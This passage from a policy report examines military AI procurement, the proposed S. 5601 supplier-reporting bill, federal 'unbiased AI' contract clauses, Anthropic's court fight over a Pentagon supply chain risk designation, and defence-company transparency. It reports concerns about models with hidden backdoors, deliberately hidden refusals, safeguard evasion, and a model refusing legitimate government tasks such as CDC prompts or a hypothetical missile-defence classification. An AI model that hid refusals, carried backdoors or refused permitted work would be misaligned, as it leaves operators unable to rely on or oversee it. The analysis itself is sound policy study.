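Secrecy can also keep data from a ministry's own testers. If the drone's training images came from a spy satellite, the tester may lack the clearance to see them, whether the developer is state-owned or private. Testers can also lose access for contractual reasons, as the Pentagon's operational test office did when work on a support contract stopped.

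The main advantage of state ownership is residual control rights, which let the owner decide matters the contract leaves open. If a contract doesn't require the software's confidence scores, for example, the ministry can still order its own firm to supply them. This advantage shrinks as contracts specify more of what the developer must provide.

A customer can also give up access it could have had. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a commentary on the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, argues that the strategy treats testing and contracting processes as obstacles that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive. A minister who wanted to move quickly could likewise tell a state-owned firm to skip the documentation.

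### The Senate bill on large AI suppliers

Under a Senate bill, the Pentagon would get some of the access to private suppliers that an owner has, without buying shares. Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026).

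The bill covers companies that have, or are seeking, Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. To be covered, a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did. The bill would therefore cover large model developers and contractors that build on their models, but not a small start-up with its own recognition software.

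The defence secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue the detailed rules. These are the main duties, as described by The Vanguard USA and by Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*:

| Deadline | What the supplier would report |
|---|---|
| With any bid, then confirmed at least every 90 days | Security practices, who has access to the model's weights (its learned parameters) and training, known or suspected security incidents, past evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions |
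| Within 72 hours of discovery | Incidents that pose an acute national security risk, such as theft of the weights |
| Within seven days of discovering that the issue is material | Serious vulnerabilities in the model and worrying behaviour |

Reporting problems when submitting a bid is valuable because the Pentagon could still choose another supplier. After a 72-hour notice, the defence secretary would have seven days to inform the House and Senate armed services committees.

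But the bill mainly concerns spies, theft and models that evade control, and a high error rate in snow might not count as a serious vulnerability. The supplier would make the first judgement. Its seven days to report would start only once it knew the problem was material, so a firm that avoided investigating might never have to report it.

The notification system grew out of a bill Gillibrand introduced in June. Under a draft of that bill (U.S. Senate, 2026), the things to report include deceptive behaviour, capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons and unauthorised autonomous action, if the supplier has not already disclosed them. These are reasonable concerns about a general-purpose model, but an evaluator of the drone would also want a list of the pictures it got wrong.

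S. 5601 is still a proposal. The Senate referred it to the Armed Services Committee, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January. Parts of it could become law through the annual defence bill. According to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks has worked on provisions in that bill that would make AI contractors report potential insider threats. Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas offered a much weaker amendment in the House in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) provides for guidance that contractors need not adopt.

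The House's July version of the defence bill would also create a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still working on the final bill at the start of December.

### The "unbiased AI" clauses

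The Pentagon has begun to ask for more documentation for a different reason. On 20 October 2026, its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, issued templates for enforcing President Trump's "unbiased AI" principles, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports. The principles require large language models (LLMs) that the government buys to be truthful and ideologically neutral.

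The templates implement a White House memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, in which Vought (2025) tells agencies to request at least four things from every LLM vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad outputs. The summary often covers training, known risks and test scores. An agency can also ask for details of training that affected accuracy, the model's standing instructions, its content filters and the results of bias tests.

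According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's version gives a contractor 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an output that seems to break the principles. The duties are material terms of the contract, so the Pentagon can act against a vendor that refuses to correct a violation. Under Vought's memo, that could include terminating the contract. This puts the Pentagon in a stronger position than the Defense Innovation Unit had with its worksheets.

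The clauses would still give the drone's tester little help. They cover LLMs, and Vought wants any request for extra information to be directly relevant to truthfulness and neutrality. In his memo, he advises agencies to avoid making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights. He also exempts national security systems, which include most systems for intelligence, command and weapons, although he encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. An agency can use the vendor's documents more broadly to compare bids if it says so when inviting bids.

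Even a willing vendor may not have the information. Vought acknowledges that vendors closer to the original developer can usually provide more, and that a reseller depends on the developer's cooperation. When the Pentagon gets Anthropic's model through Palantir, for example, a clause that binds Palantir does not automatically give the Pentagon access to Anthropic's training records.

Under the memo, an agency that develops its own LLM should document at least how it trained and evaluated the model. For a private vendor's model, detailed information about training is optional. This supports the idea that a government can expect more access to work it controls, though the example is in-house development rather than a state-owned company.

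The Pentagon's guidance is in force, but officials may adapt the wording to each purchase, and the department as a whole has no deadline to implement it. *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition* (Lyskawa, 2026) reports concerns that officials could apply the guidance's broad language unevenly and that this language could deter smaller contractors. Vought's memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the White House budget office extends it.

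A contract can give the government testing rights as well as documents, as a clause for civilian purchases shows. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, introduced the clause in September, effective 19 October. It lets the government run automated tests of an LLM for safety, truthfulness and bias, and suspend use of the model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. But Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) points out that the clause's definition of the government's data leaves out metadata and logs. An agency could therefore find that a model gave a wrong answer but lack the records that would help explain why.

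### Access by agreement

Governments also have specialist institutes that evaluate commercial models. The executive branch created the American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the Commerce Department, and Congress has never formally authorised it. A House draft bill from June 2026 would authorise the center and $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models that developers provide voluntarily, and has no legal power to demand them.

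An executive order of 2 June 2026 told American agencies to set up a framework through which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order states that this does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Developers can therefore decline to take part. Early access need not include a model's training data or weights, so government testers might see only its outputs.

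When access is voluntary, a developer that trusts the testers may explain how its model works and where it tends to fail, which is hard to compel by law. But developers with the most to hide also have the strongest reason to refuse access. A government that owned the developer could order it to take part without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler want to make access compulsory for private developers too. Their American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November and now before House committees, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) their most powerful models before release, with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment, but could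 deploy the model if the government missed its deadline. The reviews would look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so a model could pass even if it was poor at distinguishing military vehicles from civilian ones.

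## The developer's power to refuse a military use

A private developer can refuse to sell its AI for a use it considers unsafe, or sell it only on conditions. This freedom is the basis of another argument for private development:

1. A developer usually knows better than its customer where its system fails.
2. A private firm may decline work or attach terms, while the managers of a state-owned firm answer to the government that wants the system.
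3. When a developer refuses, the armed forces end up doing something different.
4. Buying from private firms therefore adds a check that state-owned firms do not provide.

Each step has problems. A company may understand its model well but know very little about war. A government can punish a firm that refuses, or buy from a rival that doesn't. And if a refusal does work, an unelected executive has limited what an elected government can do.

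The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 bears on all of these points. It also led to two court rulings that reached opposite results.

### When a rival takes the work

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven did not stop the project. Palantir and other companies continued the work, though perhaps at a different pace. Google has since returned to military work with its Gemini models.

The effect of one firm's refusal depends on how many other firms could do the work. Suppose four firms could do it and each has a 50% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, all four will refuse only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Even if each has a 90% chance of refusing, there is about a 34% chance that at least one will accept.

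Firms influence each other's decisions. One company's refusal may encourage its rivals' staff to object, but it also leaves more money for whichever rival accepts. Both happened in Anthropic's case. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic, and some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, later filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

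A firm's power to refuse also depends on how it delivers its product. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a customer, but one that hands over the model's files usually can't, so it has to refuse before delivery or build the refusal into the model's training. If a military develops a system in-house, no supplier can refuse, although the military's own engineers might object.

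### The two limits on Claude

Most of the facts about Anthropic's contract are undisputed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a relationship with the government that began well. American defence and intelligence agencies started using Claude in 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million.

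Anthropic restricts the commercial version of Claude in three ways. It trains the model to follow certain values and refuse some tasks, such as making biological weapons. It uses software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. It also requires customers to agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the monitoring software only records risk scores. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software cannot change what the model does.

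The Pentagon's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude would identify a target, decide that the conditions for an attack were met, and launch a strike on its own.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions.

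Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his reasons for the limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic held that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that a mistake could have grave consequences. Amodei attributed the limits to the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, which a developer should have, and wrote that he was not second-guessing how the military conducts operations.

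The claim that developers know their systems' limits supports Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons better than its ban on surveillance. Anthropic did raise a technical worry about surveillance, that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But it also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and a company that trains models has no special knowledge of what surveillance law should be.

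Anthropic's knowledge had gaps even on the technical side. It could not see the military's prompts or directly observe how the military used Claude. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies tested each new model before approving it, using prompts that resembled real tasks and comparing the results with human answers. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests, so military testers may have known more than the company about how well Claude did the work they gave it.

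The two sides could have tried to settle the question about weapons by testing Claude on simulated targets against an agreed error rate, but Hegseth's main objection was to a supplier having a veto, not to Claude's reliability. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns.

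### How a contract dispute became a ban

At the end of that meeting, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers national security, which can bar the supplier from defence work. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the government needs it.

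Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded in court that no law allowed him to ban all such business.

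OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's order. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day his company lost a customer, so his opinion is weak evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. If the safeguards do block some uses, OpenAI limited its product and kept the contract. The best test would be for someone independent to attempt the prohibited uses.

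The Pentagon completed the formal designation on 3 March, under two laws. Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, calls the designation unprecedented. Michael had argued in a four-page memo dated 2 March that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Other officials did not treat Anthropic as an enemy. On 4 March, Michael himself told Amodei in an email about the draft contract that they were "very close here". In April the White House discussed collaborating with Amodei on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy it.

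Anthropic's refusal also had little immediate effect on military operations. According to CNBC reporting relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed. By November, Michael was saying that the Pentagon no longer used it for "war activities". Even if that is true, the armed forces could be using another company's model for the two uses that Anthropic refused.

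### The Pentagon's case

A commander needs to know in advance whether a tool will work. Suppose a missile defence system relies on Claude to classify incoming objects, and Claude declines because the request resembles one it learned to refuse. People could die because of a restriction meant to save lives. This unexpected refusal would be a safety failure, and a ministry would have good reason to reject a product that might fail this way.

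The Pentagon also feared having to ask for permission. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a December 2025 meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A flexible limit could be harder for a commander to plan around than a fixed one, since nobody would know until the crisis came whether the company would grant an exception. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

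A military operation added to the mistrust. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in it while talking to a software supplier. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that media coverage in the court record identified the operation as the January capture of Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use. Even so, an official who heard about the conversation second-hand could reasonably have wondered what the company would do next time.

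Michael later said on CNBC, in November, that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development as well as the two prohibited uses, so companies in the Pentagon's supply chain couldn't use Claude for their main work. RedState reports that Anthropic had permitted the military to use Claude for weapons development. The two accounts may concern different terms, because Anthropic's commercial policy is stricter than its policy for the Pentagon, and some contractors may have used the commercial version.

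Accepting "all lawful uses" would still have left the military bound by the laws of war and surveillance and by the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. But senior leaders can waive the directive's reviews when the military need is urgent, and government lawyers would usually be the first to decide what the law permits. By contrast, a minister cannot waive a limit in a supplier's contract without the supplier's agreement.

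The Pentagon could also have simply stopped buying Claude. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Anthropic's lawyer Kelly Dunbar said that this was the kind of less drastic step Congress requires agencies to consider. Sharon Swingle, for the government, replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly. The government also argued that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with subcontractors' use of Claude. This is a real difficulty, because the Pentagon often gets Claude inside another company's product. But Michael did not mention it in his memo, and Lin noted that rules on barred subcontractors already exist.

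### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts. On 27 August, Lin ruled for the company in San Francisco. On 25 September, a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The main differences are:

| | California ruling | D.C. Circuit ruling |
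|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do, besides sabotage | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Advance notice to Anthropic | The Constitution required it | Prompt notice afterwards was enough |
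| Less drastic measures | The Pentagon gave no sign of having considered them | The Pentagon could reasonably find that none were available |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The wording of the laws explains part of the disagreement. Section 3252 concerns an adversary who might sabotage or subvert a military system. Lin held that the section applies to covert acts and hacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

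Section 4713 does not refer to an adversary. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, held that a company "manipulates" its product whenever it trains the product to refuse certain tasks. He did not doubt that Anthropic had "noble intentions" in doing this, but he thought its motives did not matter under this law. According to the National Law Review, he accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive and said that § 3252 was narrower.

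Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The words "otherwise manipulate" end a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions, and she argued that they should cover only similarly hostile or deceptive acts. She warned that a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", according to MeriTalk. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

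Henderson's reading seems closer to what most people would mean by a supply chain risk. The majority's reading has the advantage of not depending on the supplier's motives, since a Pentagon system may fail in the same way whether its supplier is malicious or well-meaning.

#### The dispute about motive

The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin pointed out that Hegseth ordered the designation on a Friday and Michael produced the memo to justify it the following Monday. She concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of a company that had criticised them.

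The majority thought Anthropic's speech was not the cause, because the company had called for AI safety for years without retaliation. The Pentagon had continued to seek a deal even after Anthropic published articles on the subject. Lin saw the Pentagon's willingness to keep negotiating as a reason to doubt that officials really feared sabotage. Both inferences are plausible, because the Pentagon could have tolerated Anthropic's opinions and still exaggerated the danger once the talks failed.

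The official who assessed the risk was not independent. Under Pentagon rules, the under secretary for intelligence should assess the risk before a designation under § 3252. Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, did so instead. He said that his office had taken over such assessments for AI, but Lin found that the rules had not changed. A negotiator can know a supplier well, but he also has a reason to exaggerate its faults when it rejects his terms.

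#### Could Anthropic make Claude refuse?

Anthropic's usage policy alone could not have stopped the military from using a model for a prohibited purpose. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce the policy and could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with deployed models, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

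The majority noted that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas reasoned that if Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage" when needed.

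These findings are compatible because Anthropic could not change a model it had already delivered, but could train the next one differently. A tester would therefore want to measure how often a new version refuses legitimate military tasks. Rare refusals are easier to catch than a drone's rare faults, because running thousands of prompts takes far less time than flying thousands of missions. A deliberately hidden refusal would be much harder to find, because it might appear only in circumstances the tester had not thought to include.

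The Pentagon already tested each new model before using it. Lin wrote that the record contained no explanation of why this testing would be insufficient to find hidden biases or a drop in performance. The majority gave more weight to how slow and uncertain it would be to review every system that used Claude, and accepted that Hegseth could choose a "clean break" instead.

The difference probably stems partly from how willing the judges were to second-guess a defence secretary. At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao, who joined his opinion, questioned whether the court could do so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In April, the panel had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judicial management of AI purchases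 during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same panel or the full court rehear the case. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. It also argued that the Pentagon had bypassed the notice and chance to respond that the law requires.

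On 18 November, the government urged the full court to reject the petition. It argued that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with the warnings that several contractors' lawyers have given their clients about how far the ruling reaches.

The full court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, and the court could rehear the case and still reach the same result.

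In the meantime, the Pentagon can still exclude Claude under § 4713, and defence contractors have to keep it out of the work the ban covers. Lin's ruling for Anthropic under a different law also remains in place, but it does not help the company sell to the Pentagon while the § 4713 designation stands.

### What it costs to refuse

Anthropic estimates that its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, though the company has a reason to make the damage look large. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq in November, so investors evidently thought it could prosper without the Pentagon.

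Most defence contractors couldn't refuse a military use. Lockheed Martin, for example, depends heavily on sales to the American government. A designation that cost Anthropic a small part of its business could bankrupt a drone start-up with one military customer. The power to refuse therefore depends on having other customers as well as private owners. Developers of general-purpose models have many more alternative customers than companies that make only weapons.

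The D.C. Circuit's ruling could make refusal more expensive for all of them. Suppose a firm has a $200 million Pentagon contract and would lose $2 billion in other business if the Pentagon designated it a risk. If the firm thinks that refusing would certainly end the contract but carries only a 1% chance of designation, the expected cost of refusing is $200 million + 0.01 × $2 billion = $220 million. If the chance rises to 50%, the expected cost is $1.2 billion. A firm willing to give up the contract on principle might not risk the rest of its business.

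These figures are invented. The legal risk extends beyond Anthropic. The National Law Review points out that ordinary commercial features could now count as supply chain risks. For example, a software company that can cut off customers for not paying could "deny" the government access to its product. The majority's reasoning might also cover OpenAI's safety layer if it blocks some requests, because adding such a layer changes how the product works.

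The ruling may also affect what suppliers say about safety. Suppose a developer's engineers find that a model chooses targets badly. They could tell the Pentagon and propose a limit on that use, as Anthropic did. If their employer fears a designation, it may instead deliver the model with a vague warning and leave the Pentagon's testers to find the problem. The Pentagon would then lose some of the information it most needs from a developer. It can reduce this danger by separating fault reports from requests for a veto over use, so that suppliers can report faults freely.

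### Refusal in a state-owned firm

The manager of a state-owned firm can also object to a dangerous use by warning the ministry, delaying the work or resigning. In Hart and colleagues' economic model of ownership, however, the government can replace her and still use some of her ideas. It doesn't need a designation or a court case to replace her.

How freely the managers of a state-owned developer can refuse a military use depends on how the government exercises its ownership. If the finance ministry holds the shares and the defence ministry wants the system, the finance ministry may support their refusal. Managers also have more room to decline work if the government has promised to stay out of management. But they would still be refusing the government that owns the company, and they would need to be confident that it would keep its promise in a war.

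Publicity also makes the difference between the two kinds of firm look larger than it is. Anthropic's refusal became public partly because both sides argued through the press and then went to court. A state-owned firm and its ministry could settle a similar argument in private, and outsiders might never learn of the refusal. A count of public refusals would therefore tend to understate how often managers of state-owned firms change a minister's mind.

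A firm's freedom to refuse isn't always good for safety. A private developer may decline a job because it is unprofitable or unpopular with investors, even if the system would protect soldiers. It can also decline a government test, as developers of American models still can when access is voluntary.

### Who gave the company a say?

The government's strongest complaint is about who should make military decisions. After the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reported. Hegseth had earlier contrasted the American people with "unelected tech executives".

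There is a serious argument against letting a developer refuse a military use. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut the Pentagon's budget or change the law, but they have no such power over Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If a company's terms determine how an army may fight, some military policy depends on the opinions of the company's executives and investors. People who approve of Anthropic's two limits might be less happy with a supplier that refused to let its AI help defend a country it disliked.

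Thayer (2026) makes a narrower case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He filed a brief supporting the Pentagon and wrote for the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he is concerned about the uncertainty created when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

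Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company decided only what it would sell. The government was free to choose another supplier, as Lin emphasised, and a democracy does not normally require its citizens to sell it whatever it wants. This reply is convincing when there are several good suppliers, but less so when only one company makes a product the army cannot do without, because refusing to sell is then close to a veto.

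Refusal is difficult to rely on as a safety check because the democratic objection to it grows stronger as its effect increases. Both are weakest when the government can buy elsewhere and strongest when the firm has no rivals.

The objection that these decisions belong to an elected government is stronger against a developer's ban on autonomous weapons than against a ban on mass surveillance. How a government fights its enemies is clearly a matter for that government, although the developer's technical knowledge counts in favour of the weapons ban. The developer has less relevant expertise on mass surveillance, but a government that watches its own citizens closely can find out who opposes it, and voters may then be less able to remove it.

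Congress could reduce the problem by writing limits on both uses into law. A law would have the democratic authority that a company's terms lack, and it could bind the Pentagon whether its AI came from Anthropic, a rival or a state-owned firm.

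## What legislatures, auditors and the public can see

A legislature that wants to limit how its armed forces use AI first has to find out how well the systems work. Journalists and voters need the same information but have less power to demand it.

State ownership is supposed to bring public accountability, because members of parliament can question the minister who holds the shares, state auditors can examine the accounts, and freedom of information laws may cover the company's papers. The argument for private ownership is that it leaves more evidence, because private firms go to court, report to investors, are subject to press leaks and, if they develop general-purpose AI models, publish safety reports.

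Both claims could be true and still matter little for safety, because many of these channels carry information about money and contracts. A parliament may know exactly what a drone cost without knowing how often it hits the wrong vehicle. American and Chinese cases give an idea of how far some of the channels reach:

| Channel | Case | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing in Congress | The Army's augmented-reality headset | A test result: most soldiers reported a physical impairment |
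| State audit | GAO's reviews of the Pentagon's test office and ten AI projects | Staff numbers, and whether teams followed procedures |
| Court case | Anthropic against the Pentagon | How the Pentagon tested Claude before approving it |
| Procurement notices | The PLA's AI contracts | Titles, bidders, winners and some prices |

Congress could have held the same hearing if the government had owned the headset's maker. And the military customer, not the developer, decides whether to publish most official test results. In 2026 the Pentagon removed decades of weapon test reports from public view, as The Straits Times reported.

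Freedom of information laws let people request official documents, but they usually exempt defence secrets and often exempt suppliers' confidential business information. Companies listed on a stock exchange generally have to tell investors about events that could significantly affect the share price. They might have to disclose a failed test that put a large contract at risk, but probably not a high error rate in snow that no customer had noticed.

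### An index of defence companies

*Defence Companies Index on Anti-Corruption and Corporate Transparency 2020* (Linney, 2021), from the anti-corruption group Transparency International, compares what 134 large arms companies in 38 countries disclose. The companies came from published lists of the world's 100 largest arms makers, plus the largest firm in any other country that exports at least £10 million of arms.

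Assessors used each company's website and published documents to answer up to 56 questions, each worth 0, 1 or 2 points. The points become a score out of 100 and a band from A (very high commitment to transparency and anti-corruption) to F (very low). Companies could comment on a draft and improve what they published, and 44% gave feedback.

The index's questions cover anti-corruption measures, such as whether a company protects whistleblowers or names its sales agents, and none covers product tests. Transparency International warns that the index does not measure corruption, since a company can publish good policies and ignore them.

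Linney counts 47 companies with some state ownership, which for the index starts at 10% of the shares. They had to answer extra questions about matters such as voting rights, the board and the audit committee. The share that reached bands A to C on this subject fell as the state's stake rose:

| Companies | Share in bands A to C for transparency about state ownership |
|---|---|
| Any state ownership | 36% |
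| Majority state-owned | 23% |
| Fully state-owned | 11% |

Only 12 of the 47 state-owned companies disclosed an audit committee with a majority of independent directors. For 68% of the 47, assessors found no public sign that an audit committee existed. This is evidence against the claim that public ownership brings public accountability, at least for outsiders who rely on what the companies publish. A ministry or parliament might still receive much more information in private.

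Private firms did not answer these extra questions, so the percentages cannot show whether they are more open than state-owned ones. The overall bands allow a rough comparison. Only two companies got an A, the private American firm Raytheon and Italy's Leonardo, in which the state has a large minority stake. The Chinese state groups AVIC and NORINCO got an F, but so did the private American drone maker General Atomics. In France, the majority state-owned Naval Group disclosed more than family-controlled Dassault Aviation, with a C against Dassault's E.

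The 2020 edition of Transparency International's Defence Companies Index (DCI), published in February 2021, appears to be the newest, and the organisation's website still presented it in August 2026. The *DCI 2020 Methods Paper* (2021) rules out comparisons with the 2012 and 2015 editions because the questions and method changed so much. The index therefore cannot be used to tell whether companies have become more open. It also leaves out many of the newer suppliers of military AI, including Palantir and Anduril.

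### Israeli and Turkish companies

The index covers Israel's state-owned Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) and Rafael, and the private company Elbit. The results on Transparency International's company pages, such as Transparency International's *Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI)* (2021), divide the points into those for policies and those for transparency. The table adds two Turkish companies:

| Company | State's recorded share | Policy points | Transparency points | Score | Band |
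|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafael (Israel) | 100% | 53 of 77 | 3 of 33 | 51 | C |
| Elbit (Israel) | None | 37 of 75 | 4 of 27 | 40 | D |
| IAI (Israel) | 100% | 33 of 77 | 7 of 33 | 36 | D |
| Aselsan (Turkey) | 74.2% | 23 of 77 | 14 of 33 | 34 | D |
| STM (Turkey) | Unknown | 0 of 77 | 2 of 35 | 2 | F |

One Israeli state-owned firm scored above Elbit and the other below it, so neither kind of ownership has a clear advantage. The extra questions for state-owned firms hardly affect the comparison, because IAI would score 35 instead of 36 without them. Transparency International gave Rafael the highest total of the three but only 9% of its available transparency points, compared with 15% for Elbit and 21% for IAI.

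Because IAI is state-owned, its employees can also report suspected corruption to a state agency that investigates it at state-owned companies. An engineer who thought a recognition model had passed a badly designed test might have to go elsewhere, since a bad test isn't necessarily corruption. Elbit's shares trade publicly, so it has to give investors regular financial information, but they have little use for data on how a drone's error rate varies with the weather. The index contains no evidence about how thoroughly any of the three companies tests its products.

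The Turkish comparison is between state-owned STM, which makes the Kargu-2 attack drone, and Baykar, a private drone maker. A United Nations panel reported on the Kargu-2 in 2021, but it could have examined a private company's weapon just as well, so the report is not evidence that state ownership makes a firm more accountable.

It is unclear whether STM is majority state-owned. Sayıştay (2025), the Turkish state audit office, puts the defence procurement agency's stake at 34%. Other public bodies might hold enough of the remaining shares to give the state a majority, but STM had not disclosed its shareholders' voting rights when Transparency International (2021) assessed it. Transparency International inferred some state ownership mainly because a government committee had set up the company by decree in 1991. STM's only two points in that assessment were for partial information about its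 ownership and its objectives.

Turkish state-owned companies are not all this secretive. Aselsan, in which the state held nearly three quarters of the shares, earned 42% of the transparency points available to it, more than any of the three Israeli companies. Baykar is not in the index, so the index cannot show whether it discloses more than STM.

Sayıştay's audit of the procurement agency shows what state audit can miss. The auditors reported to parliament that the agency's 2024 accounts were accurate in all important respects. They examined its finances, internal controls and whether its transactions were legal. The agency must check that suppliers deliver what their contracts require, so it ought to have some test evidence. But parliament could not learn from the audit whether a particular drone had passed its tests.

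A 2004 security law makes this harder because, as Sayıştay explains, it prevents the agency from basing the budget for projects paid for from the defence industry fund on strategic plans and performance targets. Members of parliament therefore lack an ordinary way to compare what such a project costs with what it was supposed to achieve.

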